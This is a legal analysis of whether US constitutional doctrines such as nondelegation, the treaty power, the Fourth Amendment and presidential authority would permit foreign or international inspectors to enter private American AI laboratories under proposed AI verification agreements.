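# Constitutional limits on foreign and international inspection of private US AI developers

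## What foreign inspection of an AI developer would involve, and which constitutional rules it meets

In a foreign inspection of an AI developer, officials of another country or an international organisation visit the company's offices or data centres to check that the company, and the government responsible for it, are complying with an international agreement. Researchers who want governments to limit the most advanced AI have proposed such inspections because no country is likely to hold back its own industry without evidence that its rivals are doing the same. The leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are private companies that own or lease their buildings, guard their methods as trade secrets, and can sue the federal government. A president who promised a foreign state access to their premises would still have to act within the Constitution.

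Several constitutional rules bear on such a promise. The nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress may hand its lawmaking power to others. The Appointments Clause prescribes how people must be chosen for offices with significant federal authority. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, so officials often need a warrant, and the Fifth requires compensation when the government takes private property. No American court has applied any of these rules to the inspection of an AI laboratory. Much of the law here must therefore be inferred from the nearest decisions, which concern migratory birds, a murder trial on a military base and a woman who put chemicals on her rival's letterbox.

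### Why verification needs people on site

Most proposals start from computing power. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) takes thousands of specialised chips, and an agreement can cap the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. Sites below 100 H100-equivalents may be quite difficult to find.

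Finding the chips does not show how they are being used. Their owner could be running an existing chatbot, which an agreement might allow, or training a successor, which it might not. Chips that reliably report their own use would let inspectors check this remotely, but Scher and colleagues estimate that the technology is two to five years away. Until then, they argue, inspectors must remain on site or the chips must be kept switched off.

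Research is harder to monitor than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and he considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on records and people. His list of 28 ways to check a research ban includes interviews with researchers, AI tools that screen a company's code, and full-time auditors inside the riskiest organisations, modelled on the resident inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at American nuclear power plants since 1978. He also suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by an international judge whose appointment the host country has accepted.

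AI systems may soon do much of this research themselves, and Scher notes that closely monitoring machines raises fewer legal objections than closely monitoring people. Some objections would remain for an American company, because the logs of what the machines did would still be on its servers, inside its buildings.

Lawyers have contributed little to this literature so far. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification methods, lists as a limitation that it leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty barriers, although these may constrain verification before the technical barriers do.

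### The powers that inspectors would have

The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the most detailed text available. It would stop the development of AI far beyond human ability. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern by consensus. Under it, an international technical body with its own director-general would set standards and coordinate monitoring. The United States and China would also each run a separate verification effort through their own intelligence services.

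Inspectors would enter private premises under four different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who comes, and where | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of training runs | US and Chinese inspectors, at the training site, before any run above 10²² operations | Check the code against a list of approved techniques; give or withhold written approval |
| Continuous monitoring | Inspectors, at every declared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Watch through cameras, measure power and network traffic, rerun declared workloads |
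| Embedded auditors and interviews | Auditors and interviewers from the US and China, in selected high-risk organisations | Observe research; question researchers, with their home state possibly looking on |
| Challenge inspection | A team acceptable to both the inspected and the requesting country, at any suspected site | Enter within 24 hours of the council's decision, at most 20 times a year in each country |

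A routine inspection is a periodic visit to a site declared under an agreement. A challenge inspection, a term from arms control, is a visit to any site, declared or not, because another state suspects a breach. Under the draft, the United States could veto any challenge inspection on its own soil because the council acts only by consensus. The company that owns the building has no veto, and a government that has agreed to a visit may want it to go ahead over the company's protest.

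The rules on information matter as much as the rules on entry. Inspectors could not carry storage devices or data out of a training facility. Yet the technical body could ask for copies of the model, including the finished one, and anyone with a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) has the model. The technical body would also have to give the United States and China all the information it receives that bears on compliance. Read literally, these clauses together could give China an American company's model. Scher and colleagues accept that verification risks leaking sensitive information but think the danger of superintelligence justifies the risk.

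*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2026, proposes a looser scheme called "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to frontier developers in both countries, and read-only access to company communications, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could question staff, examine hardware, and direct AI systems, including the company's own, to search the files for violations. The essay argues that inspectors would need little more than login access and a place to work, because developers already log almost everything. It answers the objection about trade secrets by arguing that Chinese spies can steal them anyway. This may be right strategically, but it is a poor legal argument, because a company's property is still protected against the government even if someone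 else might steal it. The essay does not discuss American law and treats a lack of political will as the remaining obstacle.

The newest of the three proposals, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026), is more cautious. It examines how broad governance goals could become specific claims that another country can check. It distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and the oversight-based kind is closest to an inspector's visit. Shih, Song and colleagues offer the paper to support dialogue, and expect that any arrangement acceptable to both sides will need more research, testing and talks with public authorities and industry.

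### Where things stand in December 2026

No published US agreement gives foreign officials the right to enter a company's premises to inspect its AI work. The closest agreement in force is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members accept short-notice challenge inspections at any facility on their territory. These could include an AI laboratory, but inspectors could look there only for evidence about chemical weapons, and Scher notes that no state has yet requested a challenge inspection.

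The talks between Washington and Beijing have produced much less than that. After Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit in late September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI, and a channel for warning each other of incidents. According to the official texts reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the dialogue exists to exchange views on risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

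Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, citing Reuters). The understanding appears in no written statement from the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

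Few observers expect inspections soon. Analysts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* foresee a system for notifying incidents, and one of them, the former National Security Council official Chris McGuire, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship can bear. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* forecasts layered technical and political channels, built over at least one to two years, rather than a single arms-control treaty. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump restated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In the same week, his Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Given these restrictions, the administration is unlikely to invite Chinese officials to inspect US developers' chips.

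### Forms of international agreement

Under the Constitution, Congress makes the laws, the president carries them out and conducts foreign relations, and the courts decide cases, in which they may refuse to enforce unconstitutional laws or executive acts. An AI agreement could involve all three branches, and its domestic legal force would depend on how the United States entered it.

In American usage, a treaty is an agreement that the president makes with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, under Article II. A congressional-executive agreement needs only an ordinary majority in both houses, which is how the United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993. A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own powers. Presidents make many of these, and the Supreme Court has upheld some with large effects on private parties. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981),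 it let the president suspend American companies' claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the embassy hostages, relying on a long history of Congress accepting such settlements. No comparable history supports a president ordering a company, without Congress, to open its laboratory to foreigners. The Shenzhen understanding has less weight than any of these three kinds of agreement because it is a political commitment that no American court could enforce.

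Even a treaty with the Senate's consent may not change domestic law by itself. A self-executing treaty takes effect as federal law that courts apply directly. A non-self-executing treaty binds the United States towards other countries, but courts will not enforce its obligations until Congress passes implementing legislation. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) concerned an International Court of Justice ruling that the United States must have its courts reconsider the convictions of Mexican nationals whom the authorities had never told of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that the treaties behind the ruling were not self-executing, and that the president could not make them so on his own.

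An inspection treaty would very likely need legislation. The draft by Scher and colleagues obliges each country to pass any statutes needed to penalize banned research, and Congress passed a statute in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. If Congress failed to act, a company could turn inspectors away without breaking American law. The United States would then be in breach of the treaty, and the other country could complain through diplomatic channels but would have no remedy in an American court.

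### What a treaty can and cannot authorise

The case for broad treaty power starts with *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). In 1913 Congress passed a law to protect migratory birds, and two federal trial courts struck it down, holding that the Constitution left the matter to the states. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a similar law to implement it. Missouri sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the new law by seven votes to two. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if the treaty was valid, so was a statute necessary and proper to carry it out, even if Congress might have lacked the power without the treaty.

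Missouri v. Holland may matter less for AI than it seems. Frontier developers sell across state lines and abroad, so Congress can probably regulate them under its ordinary commerce power, with or without a treaty. The harder objections to foreign inspectors concern individual rights and the structure of the federal government. Holmes's opinion does not resolve them, since he noted that the bird treaty did not violate any prohibition in the Constitution.

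In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled that the military could not try Clarice Covert, who had killed her husband, an American airman, on a base in England. An agreement with Britain let American military courts try servicemen's dependants, and a court-martial had convicted her without a jury. Justice Hugo Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation can free Congress or the president from the restraints of the Constitution. Only three other justices joined his opinion, and the two who supplied the remaining votes relied on the narrower ground that this was a capital case in peacetime. Black's principle has nevertheless become settled. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), a majority of the Court relied on it when it struck down a ban on hostile signs outside embassies, which Congress had defended partly as a duty under international law.

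If the Fourth Amendment would forbid an American official to enter a laboratory in a certain way, an AI treaty cannot make that entry lawful, though it can supply a reason for the inspection, perhaps a weighty one.

In *Bond v. United States* (2014) the Court declined to revisit Holland. Carol Anne Bond had spread toxic chemicals on the car door, letterbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, giving the woman a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and she argued that no treaty could give Congress power over a local assault. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, avoided the constitutional question by reading the act not to cover her crime. The other three justices agreed that she should win but would have decided the question. Two of them, Antonin Scalia and Clarence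 Thomas, would have held the act unconstitutional as applied to her, and Scalia directly attacked the reasoning of Holland. The 1920 decision still stands. Anyone drafting an AI inspection statute has reason to specify who must admit which inspectors, because judges may read a vague statute narrowly.

### Who could sue, and whether a court would listen

Federal courts hear only people with standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could repair. Bond's earlier Supreme Court case, *Bond v. United States* (2011), concerned this requirement. The court of appeals had ruled that only a state could complain of federal intrusion on state powers. All nine justices disagreed, holding that a person injured by a federal law may argue that it exceeds federal power, because the division of power between the federal government and the states protects individuals as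 well as governments. The Court drew support from earlier cases in which private parties had challenged breaches of the separation of powers among the federal branches.

A developer facing inspection would easily satisfy that rule. It could seek an order against the entry, or refuse and raise the Constitution as a defence if the government tried to punish it. Its employees could object to compulsory interviews, and the owner of a leased data centre could object to an intrusion on its building. Customers who feared that inspectors might read their conversations would have a weaker claim. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court held that lawyers and journalists lacked standing because they could not show that surveillance of their contacts was certainly impending. The defendants would normally be American officials, since treaties usually grant inspectors immunity from suit.

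The government might answer that foreign affairs are not for the courts to decide. Under the political question doctrine, judges do not decide issues that the Constitution commits to another branch or for which there is no legal standard to apply. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) four justices would have dismissed a challenge to the president's termination of a defence treaty with Taiwan on this ground. In 2001 a federal appeals court used the doctrine to dismiss a claim that the North American Free Trade Agreement should have gone to the Senate as a treaty. A developer's claim that an AI agreement took the wrong form could well be dismissed for the same reason.

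A claim that a particular search violated the company's own rights is a different kind of argument. *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the leading case on the political question doctrine, warns against assuming that every dispute touching foreign relations is beyond the courts' reach. In *Reid*, the justices ruled on the merits even though a foreign government was party to the agreement.

### Consent and refusal

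Most of these disputes arise only if the company refuses inspection. A search that the owner freely agrees to does not violate the Fourth Amendment. US oversight of AI already relies on companies' agreement. The companies in the White House's AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A company that had accepted foreign inspectors on similar terms would have little ground to challenge the inspection.

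Consent does not remove every legal obstacle to inspection. A landlord generally cannot consent to a search of a tenant's space, so a data centre's owner could not consent to an inspection of servers leased to a developer. A company's agreement also does not waive its employees' right not to incriminate themselves, which would matter if banned research became a crime, as Scher expects it might. Even if the company agrees, export-control law may require a licence before it shows controlled technology to a foreign national. If the government requires a company to admit inspectors in order to get something valuable, such as a federal contract or a supply of chips, a court may ask whether the company had a real choice.

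A compelled inspection raises every constitutional objection at once. Suppose the Senate has consented to an AI treaty and it is in force. Inspectors notify the US government that they want to enter a private frontier developer's laboratory in San Francisco, and the data centre it leases from another firm, within 72 hours. They plan to count chips, read training logs and interview researchers. The company has never agreed to admit them and refuses. This is an on-demand inspection, meaning a visit at short notice, requested by a foreign state or international body, without the site's agreement. The company's chances in court would depend on whether Congress has passed implementing legislation, whether the inspectors work for the Chinese government or an international agency, and whether an American official with a judge's warrant accompanies them.

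## Who may order an inspection: the limits on delegating power abroad

A foreign or international inspection of a US AI laboratory depends on three decisions. Someone must set the rule that makes a site subject to inspection, perhaps a threshold of computing power, then choose which site to inspect, and, if inspectors find something suspicious, decide whether a breach has occurred. Within the American government, Congress or an agency acting under a statute normally writes the rule, the executive branch chooses whom to investigate, and a court has the last word on whether anyone broke the rule. An agreement could give any of these decisions to a foreign state or an international agency, and the company would have a different objection in each case.

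All the objections depend on whether the foreign decision binds the company under American law. McGinnis (2009), in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, argues that only such binding decisions raise serious constitutional questions. If an international agency's request binds only the United States as a country, American officials must still decide what to require of the company, and they are accountable for that decision. An AI agreement could therefore give an agency broad powers on paper, provided they have no effect on a company until an American authority acts.

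### How much discretion Congress may give away

The nondelegation doctrine rests on Article I of the Constitution, which gives all legislative power to Congress. A strict reading of the doctrine would make modern government impossible, because federal agencies write far more rules than Congress does. In 1928 the Supreme Court adopted a lenient test that lets Congress leave decisions to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Court has struck down only two grants of power under this test, both in 1935.

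The Supreme Court most recently applied the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecommunications companies a share of their revenue, 25.2% in the first quarter of 2022, to subsidise service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. Congress set no rate or cap. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that Congress had given away its power to tax, but six justices disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority, so that courts and the public can tell whether the agency has obeyed. A direction to collect a "sufficient" amount for defined programmes met this standard because it ruled out collecting too much as well as too little. Congress must give more guidance for wider powers, such as those that affect the whole economy,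 than for narrow technical ones.

A computing threshold could easily pass this test. Congress might tell the Commerce Department to set the amount of computing at which training poses a serious risk to national security. The statute might also list the factors to weigh and the lowest threshold the department may choose.

For a few years, a majority of justices seemed ready to adopt stricter limits on delegation. In *Summer 2026 Update*, a supplement to their administrative-law casebook, Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2026) think the Court's interest in doing so is fading. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's concurrence in Consumers' Research suggested that nobody had found a workable replacement for the current test, and that the Court now had other ways to restrain agencies. One is the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress to make rules of great political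 and economic significance. An order opening leading US AI companies to foreign inspectors could well count as major. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the doctrine would require new legislation even for a purely domestic licensing system for AI models.

Courts have been even more lenient in foreign affairs. In 1934 Congress authorised President Franklin Roosevelt to ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. Prosecutors charged the Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia, and the company argued that Congress had handed the president its lawmaking power. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), the Court upheld the law by seven votes to one. Justice George Sutherland wrote that in international matters Congress must often allow the president discretion that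 would be unacceptable if only domestic affairs were involved.

Government lawyers have cited Sutherland's opinion ever since, but it would help them less here. In that case Congress had given the discretion to the elected president, and the law concerned sales to countries at war. With an inspection order, a foreign body would exercise the discretion, and the order would take effect inside California. The present Court is also less deferential than Sutherland was. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), it held that a statute on international economic emergencies did not authorise the president to impose tariffs, although tariffs are a matter of foreign commerce. According to Oyez, an online archive of the Court's cases, Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that the nondelegation doctrine does not apply to foreign commerce at all. If the Court adopted his view, Congress could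 give the president almost unlimited discretion over trade in chips, but it would remain unclear whether Congress could give the same discretion to anyone abroad.

### Whether a foreign body counts as a private one

Courts are stricter when power goes to someone outside the government. The law in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) let the larger coal producers, with the agreement of most miners, set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. The Court struck it down, objecting that Congress had empowered private persons whose interests were often adverse to those of the businesses they would govern. Congress then passed a law under which producers only proposed prices, and a federal agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). The two decisions are the foundation of private nondelegation, the rule that private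 bodies may help to regulate only under the authority of a government agency.

The challengers in *Consumers' Research* also objected to an agency's reliance on a private company. The company estimates each quarter how much money the FCC's subsidy programmes will need. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures. The FCC reviews the figures and publishes the resulting charge, which takes effect unless the FCC changes it within 14 days. The Supreme Court found this lawful because the FCC keeps the final say throughout. It also rejected a lower court's theory that a broad grant of power to an agency and the agency's reliance on a private helper could be unlawful together, even if each was lawful alone.

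This gives treaty drafters flexibility. Congress could give the Commerce Department a broad mandate and let it rely heavily on an international agency's technical advice. Congress could probably also treat the department's silence after a fixed period as approval, provided officials had examined the advice first.

No court has decided whether a foreign body resembles a private one for this purpose. The worry about adverse interests in Carter Coal applies more strongly to a rival government than to a rival coal producer. McGinnis adds that the usual controls are missing. The president cannot appoint or dismiss the staff of an international agency, Congress cannot change its mandate without persuading the other member states, and American courts generally cannot review what it does. The president may be able to leave the treaty, but McGinnis thinks this is too drastic to work as supervision.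 He compares it to letting a president abolish the entire Clean Air Act but not dismiss the official who administers it. Justice Kavanaugh has raised a similar concern about domestic agencies. According to *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, a commentary from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which campaigns for limited government, he suggested that broad grants of power to independent agencies are more troubling than grants to agencies the president controls.

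However, an international agency is a public body in which the United States usually has a vote, and a foreign state is a government. In *United States v. Mazurie* (1975), the Court let Congress authorise the tribes of a Wyoming reservation to license alcohol sales there, even by a bar whose owners did not belong to the tribes. The justices reasoned that the limits on delegation are looser when the recipient already has independent authority over the subject. China has no authority of its own over a laboratory in California, so the decision does little to support inspections by China. An international agency has only the authority that its members gave it, and it is disputed whether the United States could give it the authority to order such inspections.

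A company cannot be sure that the private nondelegation rule will survive. According to Oyez, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubted in Consumers' Research that the rule is an independent constitutional principle. A court that shared her doubts would probably look instead at who appointed the inspectors.

### Choosing the site

The closest decisions on choosing whom to inspect come from horse racing. In 2020 Congress let a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules for the sport, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, objected, and Congress gave the FTC more control over the rules. In 2024 the court accepted that this had fixed the problem with the rules but held the Authority's enforcement powers unconstitutional. It reasoned that starting investigations,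 searching for evidence and imposing penalties are executive functions, and that the FTC could review only the penalties, at the end of the process. The Supreme Court told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider in light of Consumers' Research. Hickman and colleagues report that the Fifth Circuit reached the same result in 2026.

An international agency that could send inspectors into a company without anyone else's approval would have the kind of power the Fifth Circuit denied to the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority. Letting the company complain afterwards would not help, since the inspectors would already have been inside. The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended racing law in 2023, and neither ruling binds the federal courts in California, but the Fifth Circuit's reasoning is still the best guide available to a company that wants to resist inspection.

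The delegation problem largely disappears if the agency only nominates a site and an American official who is free to refuse decides, before anyone travels, whether the visit goes ahead. McGinnis cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as an existing grant of power to search Americans' property, but the US law implementing it lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which makes it a weaker precedent than he suggests. The American veto in the draft AI agreement is a similar safeguard, but it would disappear if the council grew and began to decide by majority. Routine inspections raise less concern in any case, because a treaty can fix the sites and the frequency of visits in advance, leaving the agency little to decide.

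### Changing the rule

An AI agreement would need frequent revision. Scher and colleagues expect models trained with a given amount of computing to become more capable every year as algorithms improve, so their draft lets the parties change its thresholds after it takes effect. If they did, companies would have to comply with thresholds different from those the Senate or Congress approved.

The leading case on such later changes is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2006. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer, required rich countries to stop making the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, except for uses that its members agreed were critical. After ratification, the members set conditions for these exceptions and approved an amount for each country. Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency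 (EPA) to allow exceptions only so far as the Protocol permitted. The Council, an environmental group, sued over the EPA's rule for 2005, arguing that the rule let manufacturers make new pesticide when the members' decisions required users to draw on existing stocks first.

The court held that the decisions were not law that an American court could enforce. The judges reasoned that Congress had approved the Protocol as it stood at ratification and had not agreed to be bound by whatever the members later decided. Reading the statute otherwise would mean that Congress had given lawmaking power to an international body, which would raise serious constitutional questions. The judges treated the decisions as political commitments among governments.

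The judges did not decide whether Congress has the power to make such decisions binding. They read the statute in a way that avoided the question, as judges generally do when they can. A statute that expressly gave an agency's future thresholds the force of law would raise the question directly. The ruling had little effect on the pesticide trade, since the EPA's own rule remained valid and bound manufacturers.

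Under two existing treaties, an international body decides on a change first, and an American agency then makes the rule that companies must follow. If the members of the Montreal Protocol agree to phase out a chemical faster, section 606 of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to speed up the American schedule by issuing a regulation after public comment. When the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added new nerve agents to its list of controlled chemicals in 2019, the Commerce Department amended its regulations to match.

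Congress might go further without giving away its power. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Court upheld a tobacco inspection law that took effect at a market only if two-thirds of the growers who sold there voted for it. Congress had written the whole rule, and the growers decided only whether it would take effect. Congress could similarly write two computing thresholds into a statute and have the lower one take effect if an international agency votes for it. McGinnis would resist the analogy. He thinks Congress may make the president's power to rescue companies depend on interest rates passing a certain level, but not on the presidents of certain banks declaring that a rescue is in the public interest. *Currin* is hard to reconcile with his example, though a court could distinguish tobacco growers voting on inspection of their own crop from a foreign government voting on inspection of someone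 else's laboratory.

### Deciding that a breach occurred

*Medellín v. Texas*, the consular-rights case, is the closest Supreme Court decision on findings of breach. A 2004 ruling by the International Court of Justice covered Ernesto Medellín and 50 other named Mexicans. Medellín's lawyer had not raised the right to consular help at his trial, and under Texas law it was too late to raise it afterward. Texas refused to follow the ruling.

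The United States had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction over such disputes, and the United Nations Charter commits each member to "comply with the decision" in any case to which it is a party. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, read this as a promise between governments. He noted that a country that wins at the ICJ can go to the Security Council if the loser ignores the ruling. Automatic enforcement by American courts would have taken away the power of Congress and the president to choose whether to comply. If the ratifying governments had wanted ICJ judgments to override state law, he reasoned, they would have said so clearly. Justice Stephen Breyer and two colleagues dissented, pointing out that the Court had often enforced treaties that contained no such statement. McGinnis argues that this treaty was different because it would have let a foreign court decide what American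 law required, whereas the earlier treaties laid down rules.

The justices did not decide whether Congress could give ICJ judgments direct force if it said so clearly. Congress had passed no such law when Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

For AI, much depends on whether the agency is judging the United States or a company. An international body can freely find that the United States has broken the agreement, because that concerns relations between governments. A finding that a company has broken the law, with a fine or closure order attached, is harder to justify. McGinnis observes that even judges who are relaxed about specialised federal tribunals expect a regular federal court to have final control over those tribunals' legal rulings, and no American court hears appeals from an international agency. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), which Hickman and colleagues excerpt, the Supreme Court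 held that a defendant facing civil penalties for securities fraud is entitled to a jury in federal court, so the regulator cannot force him to defend himself before its own judge. The ruling relies on the resemblance between securities fraud and ordinary fraud, so it may not cover breach of a computing limit, which has no counterpart in older law. Even so, it would be prudent to treat the agency's report as evidence that the Justice Department could present to an American judge.

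Congress has gone further once, when it approved the North American Free Trade Agreement. The agreement set up panels of Americans, Canadians and Mexicans whose rulings on certain import duties bind US agencies, and its successor keeps them. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a constitutional challenge to the panels without deciding whether they were constitutional. World Trade Organization rulings are less intrusive because they have no force in American courts, but a country that wins a case may raise tariffs on the loser's exports until the loser complies. An AI agreement could similarly let one side suspend its own limits or stop selling chips if the other is found in breach. McGinnis warns that industries likely to suffer the retaliation would have good reason to oppose the agreement from the start.

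### The scholars' dispute

Legal scholars took up these questions after the trade and arms control agreements of the 1990s. In *The Delegation of Federal Power to International Organizations* (2000), Julian Ku warned that the United States was transferring powers that the Constitution assigns to the federal branches. John Yoo had already argued that the inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention should have been appointed as federal officers. If every foreign decision with force in American law had to be made by an officer the president appointed, no international agency could make such a decision.

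Curtis Bradley, in *International Delegations, the Structural Constitution, and Non-Self-Execution* (2003), proposed a milder remedy in which courts would presume that an international body's decisions create no enforceable American law until Congress implements them. The United States could then join such bodies while Congress remained responsible for what happened to Americans. Ku similarly proposed in 2006 that courts require an unusually clear statement before giving an international decision domestic force. McGinnis thinks Medellín reflects this approach, and the pesticide ruling also fits it.

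The main historical defence of these arrangements is David Golove's *The New Confederalism* (2003). The Articles of Confederation, which governed the United States before the Constitution, were a treaty among 13 sovereign states that gave a common body the final decision on matters such as their boundary disputes. Golove takes this as evidence that the founders thought a treaty could confer such powers. But the Constitution replaced the Articles with a government of separated powers, so what 13 allied states could delegate may not show what Congress can delegate now. Edward Swaine, in *The Constitutionality of International Delegations* (2004), accepts that international bodies are less accountable to American voters, but argues that they serve an aim of the Constitution by spreading power and so restraining the federal government. McGinnis answers that international bodies usually concentrate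 power, because they end the competition between governments. He also doubts that the Constitution seeks to spread power when doing so gives undemocratic states a say in the decisions.

Swaine also questions the line McGinnis and Bradley rely on. An obligation under international law can affect Americans even if no court enforces it, because officials feel pressure to comply. This objection has some force for AI inspections. If the president had promised another country access to laboratories, a Commerce Department official reviewing a request would know that a refusal could endanger the agreement. But a court would probably still treat the official's approval as an American decision, because foreign pressure like this is a normal part of foreign policy.

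McGinnis takes the middle position that the Constitution lets the United States give a foreign body binding power over Americans, but only by a treaty with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. His main evidence is the Jay Treaty of 1794 with Britain, which created commissions to make final rulings on debts and other disputes left over from the Revolutionary War. The Senate had approved the American commissioners, but they were a minority on the debts commission. Opponents in Congress complained that the commission was a court unknown to American law. Alexander Hamilton defended it as a proper use of the treaty power, which he said the framers had guarded by requiring a two-thirds vote. McGinnis acknowledges that nineteenth-century politicians doubted whether joint British and American courts could try slave traders, but he considers their objections too late to show what the founders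 meant.

Under this theory, a law passed by ordinary majorities in both houses could not give an agency's decisions binding force under an AI agreement. If the original treaty had not provided that force, Congress could not add it later by statute. Congress could still enact a specific decision, such as a new threshold, because it would be making the law itself. Even a treaty would remain subject to the Bill of Rights, as *Reid v. Covert* requires. No court has adopted the theory, and it would make the North American trade panels unconstitutional, since Congress created them by ordinary legislation. Bradley's presumption has far better support in case law, and drafters who followed it would avoid most of the dispute.

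### Whether a president could do it alone

A president might promise inspections in a sole executive agreement, without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. The starting point for judging that power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had no power to do so. Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence is now the accepted framework. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. Truman was in the weakest position, because Congress had considered giving presidents the power to make such seizures and decided against it.

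Supporters of an inspection agreement would cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld a settlement that suspended Americans' lawsuits against Iran and sent their claims to an arbitration tribunal in The Hague. The settlement thus let an international body decide Americans' rights. But Dames & Moore could still pursue its claim before the tribunal, and the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow. The ruling relied on a long practice of such settlements, and there is no similar practice for inspections.

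President George W. Bush also relied on Dames & Moore in the Medellín case, but the Court rejected his argument. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the claims-settlement cases rested on their own particular history, and he placed Bush in the Jackson category where presidential power is weakest. He reasoned that senators who approve a treaty without domestic force do not expect the president to supply that force. A president who ordered a developer to admit inspectors would face the same precedent, and the order would interfere with private industrial property much as Truman's did.

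The president could strengthen the argument by relying on a statute, and the best candidate is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress must periodically renew. It lets the president inspect any person's premises and records as far as necessary to administer the Act. That might support a visit by American officials studying the supply of AI chips. Using it to bring in foreigners to check compliance with a treaty would require a much broader reading, and after Learning Resources a president should not expect courts to read it generously. A president acting alone could still admit foreign inspectors to the government's own computing centres, with protection for classified information, or negotiate for access as a term of new federal contracts.

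### A threshold lowered by a factor of ten

Suppose the Senate has approved an AI treaty and Congress has passed a law to implement it, under which any American company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations must admit inspectors. Two years later, the international agency votes, over American opposition, to lower the threshold to 10²⁴. The table shows the effect on five imaginary companies.

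| Company | Largest training run (operations) | Inspectable at 10²⁵ | Inspectable at 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| B | 3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| C | 5 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes |
| D | 2 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes |
| E | 4 × 10²³ | No | No |

The number of companies subject to inspection rises from two to four. Company C resembles a real case, since Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

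The change reaches much smaller businesses. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $11 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁴ would cost about $1.1 million, and 1,000 chips could finish it in 23 days. Many companies that would never have followed the treaty negotiations could afford such a run.

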